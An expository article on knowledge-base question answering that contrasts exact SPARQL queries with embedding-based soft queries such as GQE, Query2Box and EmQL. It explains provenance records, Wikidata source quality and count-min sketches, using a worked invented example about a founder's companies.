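# Soft neural retrieval in question answering and the auditing of where answers come from

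## The question and the ideas it rests on

Question answering is the field of computing that builds systems to answer questions asked in ordinary language. Many of these systems draw on a knowledge base (KB), a store of facts in a fixed form. One long-standing design translates the question into a formal query and runs it against the stored facts. A newer design turns the question and the facts into lists of numbers, compares them, and returns whatever scores highest. The newer design can answer questions that exact lookup cannot, but its answers are harder to trace to their sources.

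A plain statement of that problem comes from people who built such a system. Sun, Arnold and colleagues (2020), in *Faithful Embeddings for Knowledge Base Queries*, took the usual KB question-answering design, which parses a question into a single exact query, and put a blend of numerical queries in its place. Their system, EmQL, set new records on some benchmarks. In the Broader Impact section at the end of the paper they wrote that the swap could leave people confused about which of three origins an answer had:

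- a highly reliable fact in the KB;
- reliable reasoning over such facts;
- noise from the new query system itself.

They worried that users would then misread uncertain predictions, which could affect whatever the answers were used for. In a neighbouring paragraph, about numerical querying in general, they also warned that the KB may contain misinformation and that the patterns a model learns may be wrong or biased. They asked there for "audit trails and recourse", so that the people a prediction affects can get an explanation of it and criticise it.

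The paper presents all of this as a risk and did not test it. It qualifies the claim about confusion with "it is possible that", and its experiments measured the accuracy of the answers, not how users understood them. The section exists because NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors submitting to that machine-learning conference to discuss both good and bad outcomes of their work. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample of that year's statements and found that they varied, among other things, in how specific and how certain the consequences were. This warning is tentative but fairly specific, since it names the part that changed and the confusion that might follow. The three reviews that NeurIPS published alongside the paper (2020) discuss its method and accuracy but don't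 mention the warning.

### Stored facts and hard queries

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines a knowledge base (KB) as a finite set of positive statements. Each statement is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, as in wonAward(Marie Curie, Nobel Prize in Physics). A KB is also called a "knowledge graph", which suits the habit of drawing the subjects and objects as points and the relations as arrows between them.

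An invented KB about a founder called Mira is small enough to check by hand:

- t1: founded(Mira, Norda)
- t2: founded(Mira, Velo)
- t3: based_in(Norda, Oslo)
- t4: based_in(Velo, Oslo)
- t5: founded(Mira, Tindra)

No triple gives a base for Tindra. A user asks: "In which cities are the companies Mira founded based?"

A hard query is a formal query that returns exactly the entailed answers, meaning those that follow logically from the stored triples. Here it would look for every city *c* such that, for some company *x*, both founded(Mira, *x*) and based_in(*x*, *c*) are in the KB. Mira founded Norda, Velo and Tindra. Norda is based in Oslo (t3), as is Velo (t4), and the KB has no location for Tindra. The query therefore returns Oslo, which anyone with the five triples can confirm. *Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two-step query form to ask for the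 location of the baseball team Aaron Judge plays for.

What the answer implies about Tindra depends on how one interprets a missing statement. Under the closed-world assumption, which Razniewski and colleagues think reasonable for something like a company's own staff database, a statement missing from the KB is false, so Tindra has no base and Oslo is the whole answer. Under the open-world assumption, which most web-scale KBs adopt, a missing statement is unknown, so Oslo is correct but perhaps incomplete. The query returns only "Oslo" in both cases, with no sign that a company was left out. Razniewski and colleagues give a worse case, in which a query for the astronomer who discovered the most planets may return the wrong person if the right one is missing from the KB. A hard query can therefore mislead too, but its advantage is that one can inspect the facts it used.

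### Why anyone softens a query

The usual reason is that KBs have gaps, and large ones have many. The websites and books behind a KB are incomplete, curators run out of time, and software that extracts facts from text misses some of them. Razniewski and colleagues report that the best models recovered only 75% of the facts in one popular extraction benchmark.

Some subjects also have thinner entries than others. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) scored entries in Wikidata, a large public KB, for how specific, well referenced and well connected they were. Of the entries for Brazilian oil paintings, 48% clustered as low-richness stubs, compared with none of those for French oil paintings. Richness differs from completeness, since an entry can have all the expected fields and still be thin, but the result suggests that how much a KB can offer depends on whom or what the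 question is about.

A real query shows the effect of one missing link. *CQD-SHAP* (2025), a paper on explaining answers of this kind, works through a query for things connected with Time Warner's subsidiaries. It has 314 correct answers. Stored triples lead to 292 of them, and the other 22 need a link that the KB lacks. One of the 22 is the film *The Animatrix*, which is connected with Warner Home Video. The KB lists 14 Time Warner subsidiaries but not Warner Home Video, so exact execution ranks the film 9,811th. This is the same problem as Tindra's missing base, except that here somebody knows the right answer.

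Wording causes a different kind of failure. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. Users of a KB therefore often use words that differ from its fixed set of relation names. Someone may ask where Mira's "start-ups" have their "head office" when the KB contains only the relations founded and based_in. The mismatch can also go beyond synonyms. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (Mohr, Dujany and Freitas, 2026) gives the example of a question about "stakes in unlisted companies", put to a KB in which that idea is called PrivateEquity.

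Sun and colleagues also wanted, for engineering reasons, a system that could learn directly from questions paired with answers, without anybody writing the correct query for each question. One of the NeurIPS reviewers explained that exact lookup makes this difficult because most training methods adjust numbers in small steps, and a lookup that either matches or fails doesn't show which small changes would help.

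Even so, a system need not give up exact answers. Mohr and colleagues soften only the translation step. Their system uses numerical similarity to guess which relations and classes in the KB the question refers to, then builds a formal query and runs it normally. Averaged over five test sets, 83.7% of the KB terms a question needed were among the system's first ten candidates, against 71.2% for a plainer method. About one needed term in six was still missing, and Mohr and colleagues point out that a query can run successfully while expressing something other than what the user asked. The answer would then come with an exact record of how a different question was answered. Incompleteness can also be worked around without neural methods. Brunink and colleagues loosen a query's conditions step by step and count the paths that then lead to each candidate answer, which requires no training.

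### What a soft query returns

An embedding is a learned list of numbers that stands for an entity, a relation, a question or a passage of text. Training adjusts the numbers until things that behave alike in the data have similar embeddings. A soft query expresses the question in embeddings and ranks possible answers by score instead of matching them exactly. *Interactive Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs with Soft Entity Constraints* (2025) describes the output of such queries as a score for every entity in the graph, showing how likely it is to meet the conditions.

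The output is therefore a ranking, and someone has to decide where to cut it off. A NeurIPS reviewer of EmQL noted that a fixed cut-off makes little sense when one question has two correct answers and another has fifty.

A soft system asked the question about Mira might rank Oslo first and Bergen second. Oslo is the entailed answer. Bergen cannot be entailed, because no stored triple mentions it. If the model learned in training that firms like Tindra tend to be in Bergen, then Bergen is a predicted answer, meaning that it needs at least one fact that the KB does not hold and the model has predicted, here based_in(Tindra, Bergen). But Bergen could also have scored well merely because its embedding is close to Oslo's, with Tindra playing no part. It would then be noise, an answer produced by error or chance in the learned model, with neither a stored fact nor sound inference behind it. The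 ranking looks the same to the user in both cases.

The 2020 warning lists stored facts, reliable reasoning and noise as the three origins of an answer. A well-founded prediction does not clearly fit any of them, yet supplying such predictions is a large part of why people build soft systems. Elsewhere in the same section, Sun and colleagues do separate entailed answers from those that rest on generalisation. It seems better to keep predicted answers as a separate category, because a prediction may be right, and a user who knows it is a prediction can check it.

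Noise can also damage answers that can be deduced from the KB alone. Sun and colleagues found that earlier soft systems sometimes disagreed with plain deduction even when the KB held everything required. In the example, Oslo could rank lower or drop off the list even though t1 to t4 are still in the KB.

### Provenance and support

"Where did this answer come from?" can be a question about provenance or about support. Provenance is the facts, passages, steps and model memory that the answer depended on. Support is agreement between a source and an answer, whether or not the source helped produce it.

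Suppose a local newspaper reports that Tindra has its head office in Bergen. The article supports the answer "Bergen", but if the model never encountered the article, it is not part of the answer's provenance. A system that displayed it as the source would give the user a decent reason to believe the answer but a false account of how the model produced it.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, found that researchers were using "attribution" for two ideas. They distinguished corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support the output, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that influenced the model to produce it. Their legal example shows why someone might want both. Someone relying on a machine-drafted document needs sources that confirm it follows local law, whether or not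 the model has seen them. They may also want to know which earlier documents the draft borrows from, because small changes of wording matter in law.

The distinction between support and provenance matters most when an answer is wrong. *ContextCite* (2024) considers a model that misreads a fact in its context. A search for text that supports the mistaken statement may find nothing, but a search for the statement's provenance would find the misread fact, which someone could use to correct the statement.

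In a hard query, provenance and support coincide, so people used to databases rarely have to distinguish them. Triples t1 and t3 support the answer Oslo, and they also produced it. In a soft system, provenance and support can differ even when the answer is right. The system might rank Oslo first because many companies in its training data are in Oslo, without using t3 or t4. Oslo would still be entailed, because entailment depends on how an answer relates to the KB, not on how a system arrived at it. Displaying t1 and t3 beside the answer would correctly show its support but misstate how the system produced it.

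### Four tests of an auditable answer

The 2020 warning asked for audit trails without setting out what one must contain. An audit trail, for this purpose, is a stored record from which someone else can reconstruct how an answer was produced. Four tests make the demand more definite:

1. A record of the answer's origin exists.
2. The record is true to what happened.
3. The intended user can use it.
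4. It leads to correction.

An ordinary computer log may fail even the test of existence. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. A line showing that the system received the question about Mira at 10:02 and returned "Oslo, Bergen" would fit that definition, but it would include nothing about t5 or a guessed base for Tindra, so it would not show where the answer came from.

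A record of an answer's source can be readable without being true. If the system shows t5 as its source for Bergen, the record is short and anybody can read it. But t5 contains only the fact that Mira founded Tindra. The city came from something else, and the record omits the step a user would most want to question. The opposite failure is a complete dump of the embeddings and scores behind the ranking. Every number in it could be accurate, and it would still be useless to the person deciding whether to send a contract to Bergen. An engineer could perhaps use it, so the test has to name an intended user.

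NIST (2021) proposed similar requirements in a report on explainable artificial intelligence: systems should give evidence or reasons for their outputs, individual users should be able to understand the explanations, and the explanations should correctly reflect the process that generated the output. These correspond closely to existence, usability and truth. NIST's remaining principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. This principle bears more on whether Bergen should have appeared at all than on whether anyone can trace it afterwards.

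NIST's four principles leave out one requirement, correction. It is close to what Sun and colleagues meant by recourse, which is a way for an affected person to have an answer explained, challenged and put right. Finding a source that contradicts an answer is not enough to correct it. Worledge and colleagues observe that checking a model's output against outside sources does little to explain why the model produced it, so it offers limited help in changing the model's behaviour. In the hard case the remedy is fairly clear. If Velo has moved to Trondheim, someone edits t4, and the next run of the query returns both Trondheim and Oslo. If Bergen is wrong, there is no triple to edit. Someone could add Tindra's true base to the KB, but the pattern that produced Bergen lies in the model's learned numbers, and the new triple may not change it.

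## How an exact query records where its answer came from

A hard query starts with a parser, the part of the system that turns the user's question into formal terms. For the question about Mira's companies, the parser could produce this query in SPARQL, the standard language for querying stores of triples (SQL does the same job for databases made of tables):

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?city
WHERE { :Mira :founded ?company .
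        ?company :based_in ?city }
```

Each word with a question mark is a blank. The KB software looks for every way to fill the blanks so that both conditions match stored triples, then keeps only the city. It finds one way through Norda (t1 and t3) and another through Velo (t2 and t4). Both give "Oslo", which the software returns only once because the query includes the word DISTINCT.

The saved question, query and result of an ordinary run don't include the triples that matched. If the KB hasn't changed, anyone with the query can find those triples by running a version that also returns them. If the KB has changed, the new run may match different triples, so it is safer to record the matches during the original run.

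### Why, how and where

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) compares several kinds of record that database researchers use to track where a query's answer came from. Here is what each would record for Mira's KB.

| Kind of record | What it keeps | Record for "Oslo" |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | every triple that contributed | t1, t2, t3, t4 |
| Why-provenance | groups of triples, each enough on its own | {t1, t3} and {t2, t4} |
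| How-provenance | how the query combined the triples | t1·t3 + t2·t4 |
| Where-provenance | the place the value was copied from | the object of t3 and the object of t4 |

Lineage is rather coarse, because its flat list doesn't show that t1 and t4 together prove nothing about Oslo. Where-provenance is narrower than the others and leaves out t1 and t2, because the query used them only to reach the two companies. It suits someone who spots a misspelt city and wants to know which entry to fix.

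*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced how-provenance. Every stored fact gets a label, and the query multiplies the labels of facts it needs together and adds the results when there are alternative ways to reach the same answer. Oslo therefore carries t1·t3 + t2·t4. Such an expression is called a provenance polynomial, and it follows the rules of school algebra except that there is no subtraction.

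Green and colleagues wanted something richer than a flat list because a flat list can hide which facts an answer really needs. In their example, two rows of a query's output have the same contributing facts, r and s. The polynomials are 2r² + rs for one row and 2s² + rs for the other. If r turns out to be untrustworthy, one can set it to zero. The row with 2r² + rs then disappears, while the other keeps 2s² and survives. (Confusingly, Green and colleagues call the flat list "why-provenance", a name that Cheney and colleagues keep for the grouped version.)

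For Oslo, why-provenance and the polynomial carry the same information because the query uses no triple twice. They differ when a query uses one fact more than once. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) gives the example of a traveller planning a route from a table of border crossings. One route from Argentina to Brazil has the polynomial a²·c·b, where the square shows that the traveller crosses from Argentina into Brazil twice. Why-provenance drops the square. Even the polynomial omits the order of the crossings, because a·c·b equals c·b·a.

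All four kinds of record can also change with the wording of the query. Cheney and colleagues take a simple query and add a redundant condition, which changes none of its answers on any database. The polynomial for one answer goes from t to t² + t·t′, but the set of smallest sufficient groups, here just {t}, stays the same. Auditors comparing records from differently worded queries should probably compare these sets.

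### Calculating with a polynomial

Once a polynomial is saved, one can answer later questions without rerunning the query by substituting values for the labels. Suppose Norda has left Oslo and someone withdraws t3. Setting t3 to zero and the other labels to one gives 1·0 + 1·1 = 1, so Oslo remains an answer because Velo is still there. If t4 is withdrawn too, the total is zero and Oslo is no longer an answer. With every label set to one, the total is two, which is the number of ways the query reaches Oslo. Green and colleagues proved that this substitution always gives the same result as running the query on the altered values, provided the query uses only operations such as matching, joining and merging.

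Probabilities can't simply be added. If each of the four triples independently has a 0.9 chance of being true, then each route to Oslo has a chance of 0.81, and adding the two gives 1.62, which is not a valid probability. The plus sign has to mean "or", and the chance that at least one route holds is 1 − 0.19², or about 0.96. This calculation is this simple only because the routes share no triple. *SPARQLcirc* (Wu, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of routes that do, from a small graph of drug interactions. Two chains lead from aspirin to omeprazole, with probabilities of 0.680 and 0.471, and both end in the same link. Treating them as independent gives 0.831, but the correct probability is 0.774. The polynomial makes the shared link visible, although the exact calculation can become intractable on large graphs.

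Some KBs also contain general rules, such as "a firm is based where its head office is". Ordinary databases usually treat such rules as part of the query and don't label them. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza, 2023) labels the rules as well as the facts. If Norda's base followed from a stored head office fact labelled h and a rule labelled r, the product t1·t3 would become t1·h·r, and an auditor who distrusted the rule could set r to zero.

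### Getting the record out of real software

A database does none of this by default. The usual technique, described in *Optimizing Provenance Computations* (2017), is to rewrite the query so that it carries the labels along with the data. ProvSQL, an add-on for the PostgreSQL database, can track which cell each output value came from, but according to its *Where-Provenance* manual page, this feature has to be turned on and then slows every query.

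A public KB poses another difficulty because outsiders can query it but cannot install anything on it. Wu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the user's query into several ordinary SPARQL queries that return pieces of the provenance expression. Each product or sum in the expression gets a name that the query computes from its content, so pieces from separate queries that describe the same product have the same name and can be joined. They form a single network covering all the answers, where each shared part occurs only once. Earlier tools of this kind, SPARQLprov and NPCS, return a separate expression for every answer and repeat the shared parts.

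Wu and colleagues tested their method on three database engines, with data that included 1.78 billion Wikidata statements. Its running time compared better with that of NPCS as the number of routes to the answers grew. The merging counts a repeated piece only once, so t + t becomes t. The result still shows whether Oslo would remain an answer without t3, but not how many times the query reached Oslo. The method also needs an identifier for every triple, which Wikidata's statements have.

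An exact query can therefore have an accurate record of how it produced its answer, but only if someone decided beforehand to collect that record or kept enough to repeat the run.

### Optional clauses and negation

For the queries that Green and colleagues covered, deleting a fact can remove answers but never create one. Some SPARQL clauses break this rule. OPTIONAL adds a detail where the KB has it and leaves a blank where it does not, while MINUS and NOT EXISTS exclude results that match some condition.

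Damásio, Analyti and Antoniou (2012) illustrate the problem with three triples in *Provenance for SPARQL queries*. David has an account at a bank (t1), Felix has an account at a games site (t2), and the bank has a homepage (t3). These labels are from their example, not Mira's. A query for everyone's accounts, with homepages where available, returns David's account with the bank's homepage. Removing t3 replaces that row with a different one, which lists David's account with a blank for the homepage.

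Their solution uses subtraction. The row with the homepage has the label t1·t3, and the row with the blank has t1·(1 − t1·t3). While both facts stand, the second expression equals 1·(1 − 1) = 0, so the row is absent. If t3 is set to zero, the expression equals one and the row appears. The record therefore includes a result that is currently absent but would appear if a fact were withdrawn. Other researchers had argued that the existing algebra could not handle OPTIONAL, and this construction refuted that claim.

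An optional clause could also fix the weakness in the query about Mira. A query for the companies she founded, along with each company's base if known, returns Norda with Oslo, Velo with Oslo, and Tindra with a blank. The original query left no sign of Tindra in its result or in the polynomial, which does not contain t5.

Tindra's own label is less helpful. No triple gives Tindra a base, so the subtracted part is zero and t5·(1 − 0) is t5. Felix's row in the example by Damásio and colleagues has the plain label t2 for the same reason. If a user asked which of Mira's companies have no base, the system would answer "Tindra" and give t5 as its provenance. But t5 shows only that Mira founded the company. The answer also depends on the absence of a base, for which there is no triple to display. Under the open-world assumption, an editor may simply have forgotten to add one. An auditor would need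 the query text to notice that the answer depends on missing data.

Allowing chains of any length causes a separate problem when the graph contains loops. In the drug graph, aspirin interacts directly with warfarin (p1), but a chain can also return to aspirin and use the same link again, any number of times. The full polynomial would therefore have infinitely many terms, beginning p1 + p1²·p6·p7·p8. Wu and colleagues discard any chain that contains all the triples of a shorter one between the same points, which leaves p1. Discarding these chains does not affect whether the answer stands.

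### How reliable is a stored fact?

Each of these records traces an answer back only as far as the triples. The polynomial shows that Oslo depends on t3 or t4, but to judge whether Norda really is in Oslo, a reader needs to know where t3 came from. The 2020 warning described facts in the KB as "highly reliable", and readers can partly check this for Wikidata because its editors are supposed to give a source for nearly every claim.

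Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, took a random sample of a fifth of Wikidata, about 196 million claims, and found that 77% had at least one reference, a share that had been rising. Some of the other claims need no reference, such as the claim that the sun is a star. The researchers then used scripts, paid online workers and their own judgement to assess 2,310 references in six languages. About 92% supported their claim, but only 67% came from a source that counts as authoritative under Wikipedia's rules. The authoritative share ranged from 95% for Dutch and 91% for English to 52% for Japanese and even less for Swedish. Most of the Swedish references point to projects of Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia and Wikidata.

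The 92% measures support. A page can support the claim that Norda is in Oslo even if the editor got the fact elsewhere and added the page afterwards. The study did not examine this possibility.

How often a reference supported its claim depended heavily on the reference's form. Of the references with a direct web address, 90% supported the claim, compared with 26% of those that only named a source by pointing to its Wikidata entry, without linking to the relevant page. References that led to a Wikipedia page did best, at 98%, and were also the easiest to use. The Wikidata community has nevertheless been trying to replace them because Wikipedia is not a primary source.

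A correct reference can also be of little use to a reader. About two thirds of the web addresses in one sample led to data in a format meant for software. In the same sample, 92% of the addresses worked, but three of the five used in the most reference entries returned errors. One reference to an astronomical catalogue backs more than 1.5 million claims, so one broken link could leave many claims without a source that readers can open. These figures are from 2021, and Wikidata has changed since.

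The word "fact" also needs care because Wikidata lets editors record conflicting claims side by side as long as each has a source. If one register listed Norda in Oslo and another listed it in Bergen, the KB could hold both claims, and an exact query could return both cities with a flawless record of the source for each.

Other faults cause a query to miss answers. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021) examined the whole KB and reported duplicate entries, classification mistakes and missing statements. If Mira had two entries, with Velo under one and Norda under the other, a query that started from either would miss a company. Missing statements are much harder to count than missing references, because counting them requires an independent list of what should be there. The Time Warner query in *CQD-SHAP* had such a list, and about 7% of its correct answers could not be reached from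 the stored triples, though this is only one query.

"Highly reliable" fairly describes much of Wikidata, at least where a fact has a direct and authoritative reference. But being in a KB doesn't by itself make a fact highly reliable, and if a system showed t3 without its reference, the user couldn't tell whether it had such support.

### A perfect record of the wrong answer

Suppose Mira's KB also contains t6: based_in(Mira, Stavanger), because she lives there. Although the user asked about the companies, a parser could attach the word "based" to Mira and produce a query for the city where she is based. The system would answer "Stavanger", with the polynomial t6. The triple exists, it may have an excellent reference, and setting it to zero would correctly remove the answer. Everything in the record would be true, even though the query doesn't match the user's question.

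A more detailed polynomial would not expose this mistake, because the polynomial covers only what happened after the parser had finished. Somebody has to compare the query with the question. The query is therefore the most important thing to save in a hard pipeline, but it is also the part that ordinary users are least likely to read. Deutch and Gilad assume that non-specialists cannot be expected to understand complex notions of provenance, so their system lets people point to relevant rows of data instead. Displaying the matched rows might help in the Stavanger case, since a user who saw "Mira, based in, Stavanger" might notice that no company was involved. Experiments would be needed to find out whether people do notice such mistakes.

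### Language models that write the query

Language models now often do the parsing. When a model writes a whole query in one attempt, it may use relations that aren't in the KB, and a single wrong relation name can make the query fail. *KBQA-R1* (2026) describes a system that builds the query in steps. The system runs on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, and answers questions using Freebase, an older public KB.

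The model can take six actions: follow a relation from an entity, intersect two partial results, pick a maximum or minimum, compare with a number, restrict by time, or count. Software converts each action into part of a formal query, runs it, and gives the model the resulting entities. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, chooses its next action, and continues until it gives a final answer.

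This hard pipeline has a soft component. When the model proposes a relation, the software compares the embedding of the proposed name with those of the relations the entity has. If the best match scores at least 0.95, the software uses it. Between 0.3 and 0.95, it still uses the match but also lists the leading candidates to signal doubt. Below 0.3, it rejects the action and shows the model which relations are available. Without this check, the score on GrailQA, one of three sets of test questions, fell from 86.1 to 67.1. The score fell to 49.8 when the model had to write all its actions in a single turn, with no feedback from the database.

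Those scores are F1, which combines the share of returned entities that are right with the share of right entities that are returned. The full system scored 83.4 on WebQSP and 53.8 on GraphQuestions, which contains harder, multi-step questions. On GrailQA it returned exactly the right set of entities for 83.9% of questions. The tests supplied the correct KB entry for each entity named in the question. In ordinary use a system must first find the right Mira, and errors at that stage would lower these scores.

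The training rewards the model for how closely its list of entities matches the correct list, with a small bonus for proper formatting. An earlier stage of training uses correct sequences of actions, but this reward does not compare the model's query with a correct query, so a wrong query that happened to return the right entities would receive the same reward as a correct one.

General-purpose models also did better with the six actions than without them. On 500 questions, Claude 4.6 Sonnet averaged 55.1 when it wrote SPARQL directly and 71.6 when it used the actions and feedback. The small trained model averaged 79.0. Newer models have replaced Claude 4.6 Sonnet, so the gap may be smaller now.

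One complete example in the paper shows how much of such a run an outsider can inspect. The question is which short story has a character who also appears in "Doing Clarence a Bit of Good". The model first proposes a relation called character_appearing. The software's reply shows that it ran appears_in_stories instead and found the character Reggie Pepper, so an auditor can see the substitution. When the paper prints the run again beside an older system's, the model's action already has the corrected name, and the substitution is no longer visible.

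The older system, KBQA-o1, received only a repeat of its own actions, without any results from the database. On this question it followed a relation in the wrong direction, then abandoned that part of the query and returned nothing. A user can at least tell from an empty answer that something went wrong, but could not tell that from the answer "Stavanger".

KBQA-R1 then finds seven stories that feature Reggie Pepper, and its next action confirms that all seven are short stories. In its written reasoning, the model removes "Doing Clarence a Bit of Good" itself from the list and correctly answers with the other six. It makes this exclusion outside the query, which returned all seven, because none of the six actions can express "other than this one". Someone who reran the saved query would get a story that the user never saw, and only the model's own account would explain why it was removed.

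## How an embedded query mixes stored facts with guesses

The hard pipelines described so far all end by matching a formal query against stored triples, so one can record which triples matched. Query embedding instead turns the question into a position in a space of numbers and returns the nearest entities.

*Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues, 2018) presents graph query embedding (GQE), a method for answering questions over graphs with missing links, such as which drugs are likely to target the proteins associated with two given diseases. The time GQE takes grows only in proportion to the number of links in the query. A more thorough method would estimate how likely every possible link is and then try every combination that could satisfy the query, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

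### Questions as points and boxes

GQE gives every entity an embedding, a vector that can be read as a point in space. It gives every relation a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. For the question about Mira's companies, the software multiplies Mira's vector by the matrix for founded, then multiplies the result by the matrix for based_in. The final vector represents the whole question. Each entity's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the question's, which measures how closely their directions match.

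Norda, Velo and Tindra never appear in this calculation. The intermediate vector stands for "the companies Mira founded" in general, and no step looks up t1 or t3. Those triples, like all the others in the KB, helped set the vectors and matrices during training. A complete log of the run would contain only a few vectors and a list of scores, with no triple that anyone could check or withdraw.

A single point is an awkward way to represent a question with many answers. *Query2box* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020) instead represents the question as a box, with a centre and a size in each dimension. Entities are still points, and an ideal box would contain all the answers and no other entities. Following a relation moves the box and usually enlarges it, while joining two conditions with "and" produces a smaller box.

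In an invented two-dimensional example, Mira starts as a box of zero size at (1, 1). The relation `founded` moves the box by (2, 1) and `based_in` moves it by (1, 1), and each extends it by half a unit in every direction. The final box is centred on (4, 3) and extends one unit each way. Query2Box measures an entity's distance by adding its distance to the box and the remaining distance to the centre, which is multiplied by 0.2 in this example.

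| City | Position | Outside the box | Inside the box | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (4.5, 3) | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bergen | (4, 3.5) | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Trondheim | (6, 3) | 1 | 1 × 0.2 | 1.2 |

Oslo and Bergen tie, although stored triples lead to Oslo and no triple mentions Bergen.

Questions with "or" need different treatment because two boxes in different places don't combine into one box. Ren and colleagues proved that this problem affects any method that draws one boundary per question. If a KB supports many queries whose answers don't overlap, "or" can combine them into an enormous number of different answer sets, and such a method needs roughly as many dimensions as there are non-overlapping queries. In FB15k, a test KB with 14,951 entities, they found 13,365 such queries. Query2Box therefore keeps a separate box for each alternative and uses an entity's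 distance to the nearest one.

### One score for two kinds of answer

Hamilton and colleagues define the training target as a score of 1 for every true answer, whether or not stored triples lead to it, and 0 for everything else. If Tindra really is in Bergen, a perfectly trained model would give both Oslo and Bergen a score of 1. This tie is the intended result, so more decimal places would not separate the two cities. The score estimates whether an entity is an answer, and the model is not trained to show how that answer relates to the stored facts.

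Real models can misplace both missing answers and stored ones. Ren and colleagues trained Query2Box to pull answers derived from stored triples towards the box and push other, randomly chosen entities away. A random entity may be a correct answer that the KB lacks, so training could push Bergen away even if Tindra is there. A stored answer can also end up far from the box, since the model has to fit all the facts in the KB with the same limited set of numbers.

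Avoiding that competition would take a lot of memory. Hamilton and colleagues proved that GQE can reproduce the stored answers exactly if each vector has about as many entries as the KB has entities. Their drug graph had about 97,000 entities, so the matrix for a single relation would need more than nine billion numbers. Practical systems use vectors with a few hundred entries, so they lose that guarantee.

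The usual tests did not show how much this mattered. Ren and colleagues scored Query2Box only on answers that required at least one missing triple. That was sensible for measuring what exact lookup cannot do, but a system could fail to return Oslo, which exact lookup would find, without lowering its score.

### How EmQL follows a relation

*Faithful Embeddings for Knowledge Base Queries* describes EmQL (Embedding Query Language), a system designed to keep the stored answers while still allowing guesses. Unlike GQE and Query2Box, EmQL searches the stored triples while answering. It also attaches a compact record of membership, called a sketch, to each set of entities it handles.

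EmQL represents a set by a weighted centroid and a sketch. The centroid is the sum of the members' embeddings, each multiplied by that member's weight. It marks a region of similar things, such as mid-size US cities, but many entities outside the set may lie in the same region, and the sketch is used to exclude them.

To find the companies Mira founded, EmQL does the following:

1. It takes an embedding for every stored triple, made by joining the embeddings of the relation, the subject and the object end to end.
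2. It builds a query vector of the same length from the centroid for founded, the centroid for Mira, and zeros where the object would go. A preset number controls how much the relation counts.
3. It finds the *k* triples with the highest inner product with the query vector. An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so the zeros make the object irrelevant.
4. It scores each of those triples.
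5. It adds up the scores of triples that have the same object, which gives that object's weight in the new set.

The scoring formula in step 4 has three factors:

```
score(triple) = weight of its relation in the relation sketch
              × weight of its subject in the subject sketch
              × softmax(inner product with the query vector)
```

Softmax turns the inner products into positive shares that add up to one. Suppose t1, t2 and t5 each get 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 goes to a triple about another founder, Lena. The subject sketch contains only Mira, so Lena's weight is zero and her triple drops out. That leaves Norda, Velo and Tindra with 0.3 each.

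EmQL then repeats the process with based_in. If t3 and t4 have shares of 0.4 each, Oslo's weight is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24. This sum has the same form as the provenance polynomial t1·t3 + t2·t4, but replacing the labels with numbers loses the record, since nobody can work back from 0.24 to the four triples.

Bergen cannot appear in this result, because every object in it comes from a stored triple. To test guessing, Sun and colleagues therefore removed the sketch from the final set and ranked entities by the centroid alone. In Mira's case the centroid is a scaled copy of Oslo's embedding, so Bergen might come second only because its embedding resembles Oslo's, which would make its ranking noise.

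### The count-min sketch

EmQL's sketches are count-min sketches, an existing data structure for storing many weights in a small space. A sketch is a grid with several rows of slots. Each row has its own hash function, a fixed rule that assigns every entity to one slot in that row. To store an entity, the software adds the entity's weight to its slot in every row. To look up the weight, the software reads those slots and takes the smallest value.

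For example, a sketch with two rows of four slots might store only Oslo, with a weight of 1. Oslo uses slot 2 in the first row and slot 4 in the second, and the other slots contain zero.

| City looked up | Slot in row one | Slot in row two | Values found | Smallest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 2 | 4 | 1 and 1 | 1 | accepted |
| Bergen | 2 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | rejected |
| Tromsø | 2 | 4 | 1 and 1 | 1 | wrongly accepted |

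Bergen shares a slot with Oslo in only one of the two rows, so the sketch can tell them apart. It cannot distinguish Tromsø from Oslo, because they share a slot in both rows. Since weights are never negative, these collisions can only raise a value. A sketch made directly from a set may therefore include a non-member, but it never leaves out a member.

More rows make a complete collision less likely. Sun and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong value in one lookup is at most 1/2^D, where D is the number of rows, if each row has more than twice as many slots as the set has members and the hash functions are random and independent. This limit is one in four for the two-row sketch and about one in a million for the 20 rows used in their main experiments.

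A second theorem covers a whole list of lookups. To get every candidate in a list of size C right with probability at least 1 − δ, the sketch needs more than log₂(C/δ) rows. With 20 rows and 1,000 candidates, the chance of any mistake is about one in a thousand. The theorem assumes that the list includes every member of the set. If the search misses Oslo, the sketch cannot accept it. This can happen when the members of a set have little in common, as in Sun and colleagues' example of a set containing a kangaroo and an ashtray, whose centroid is far from both.

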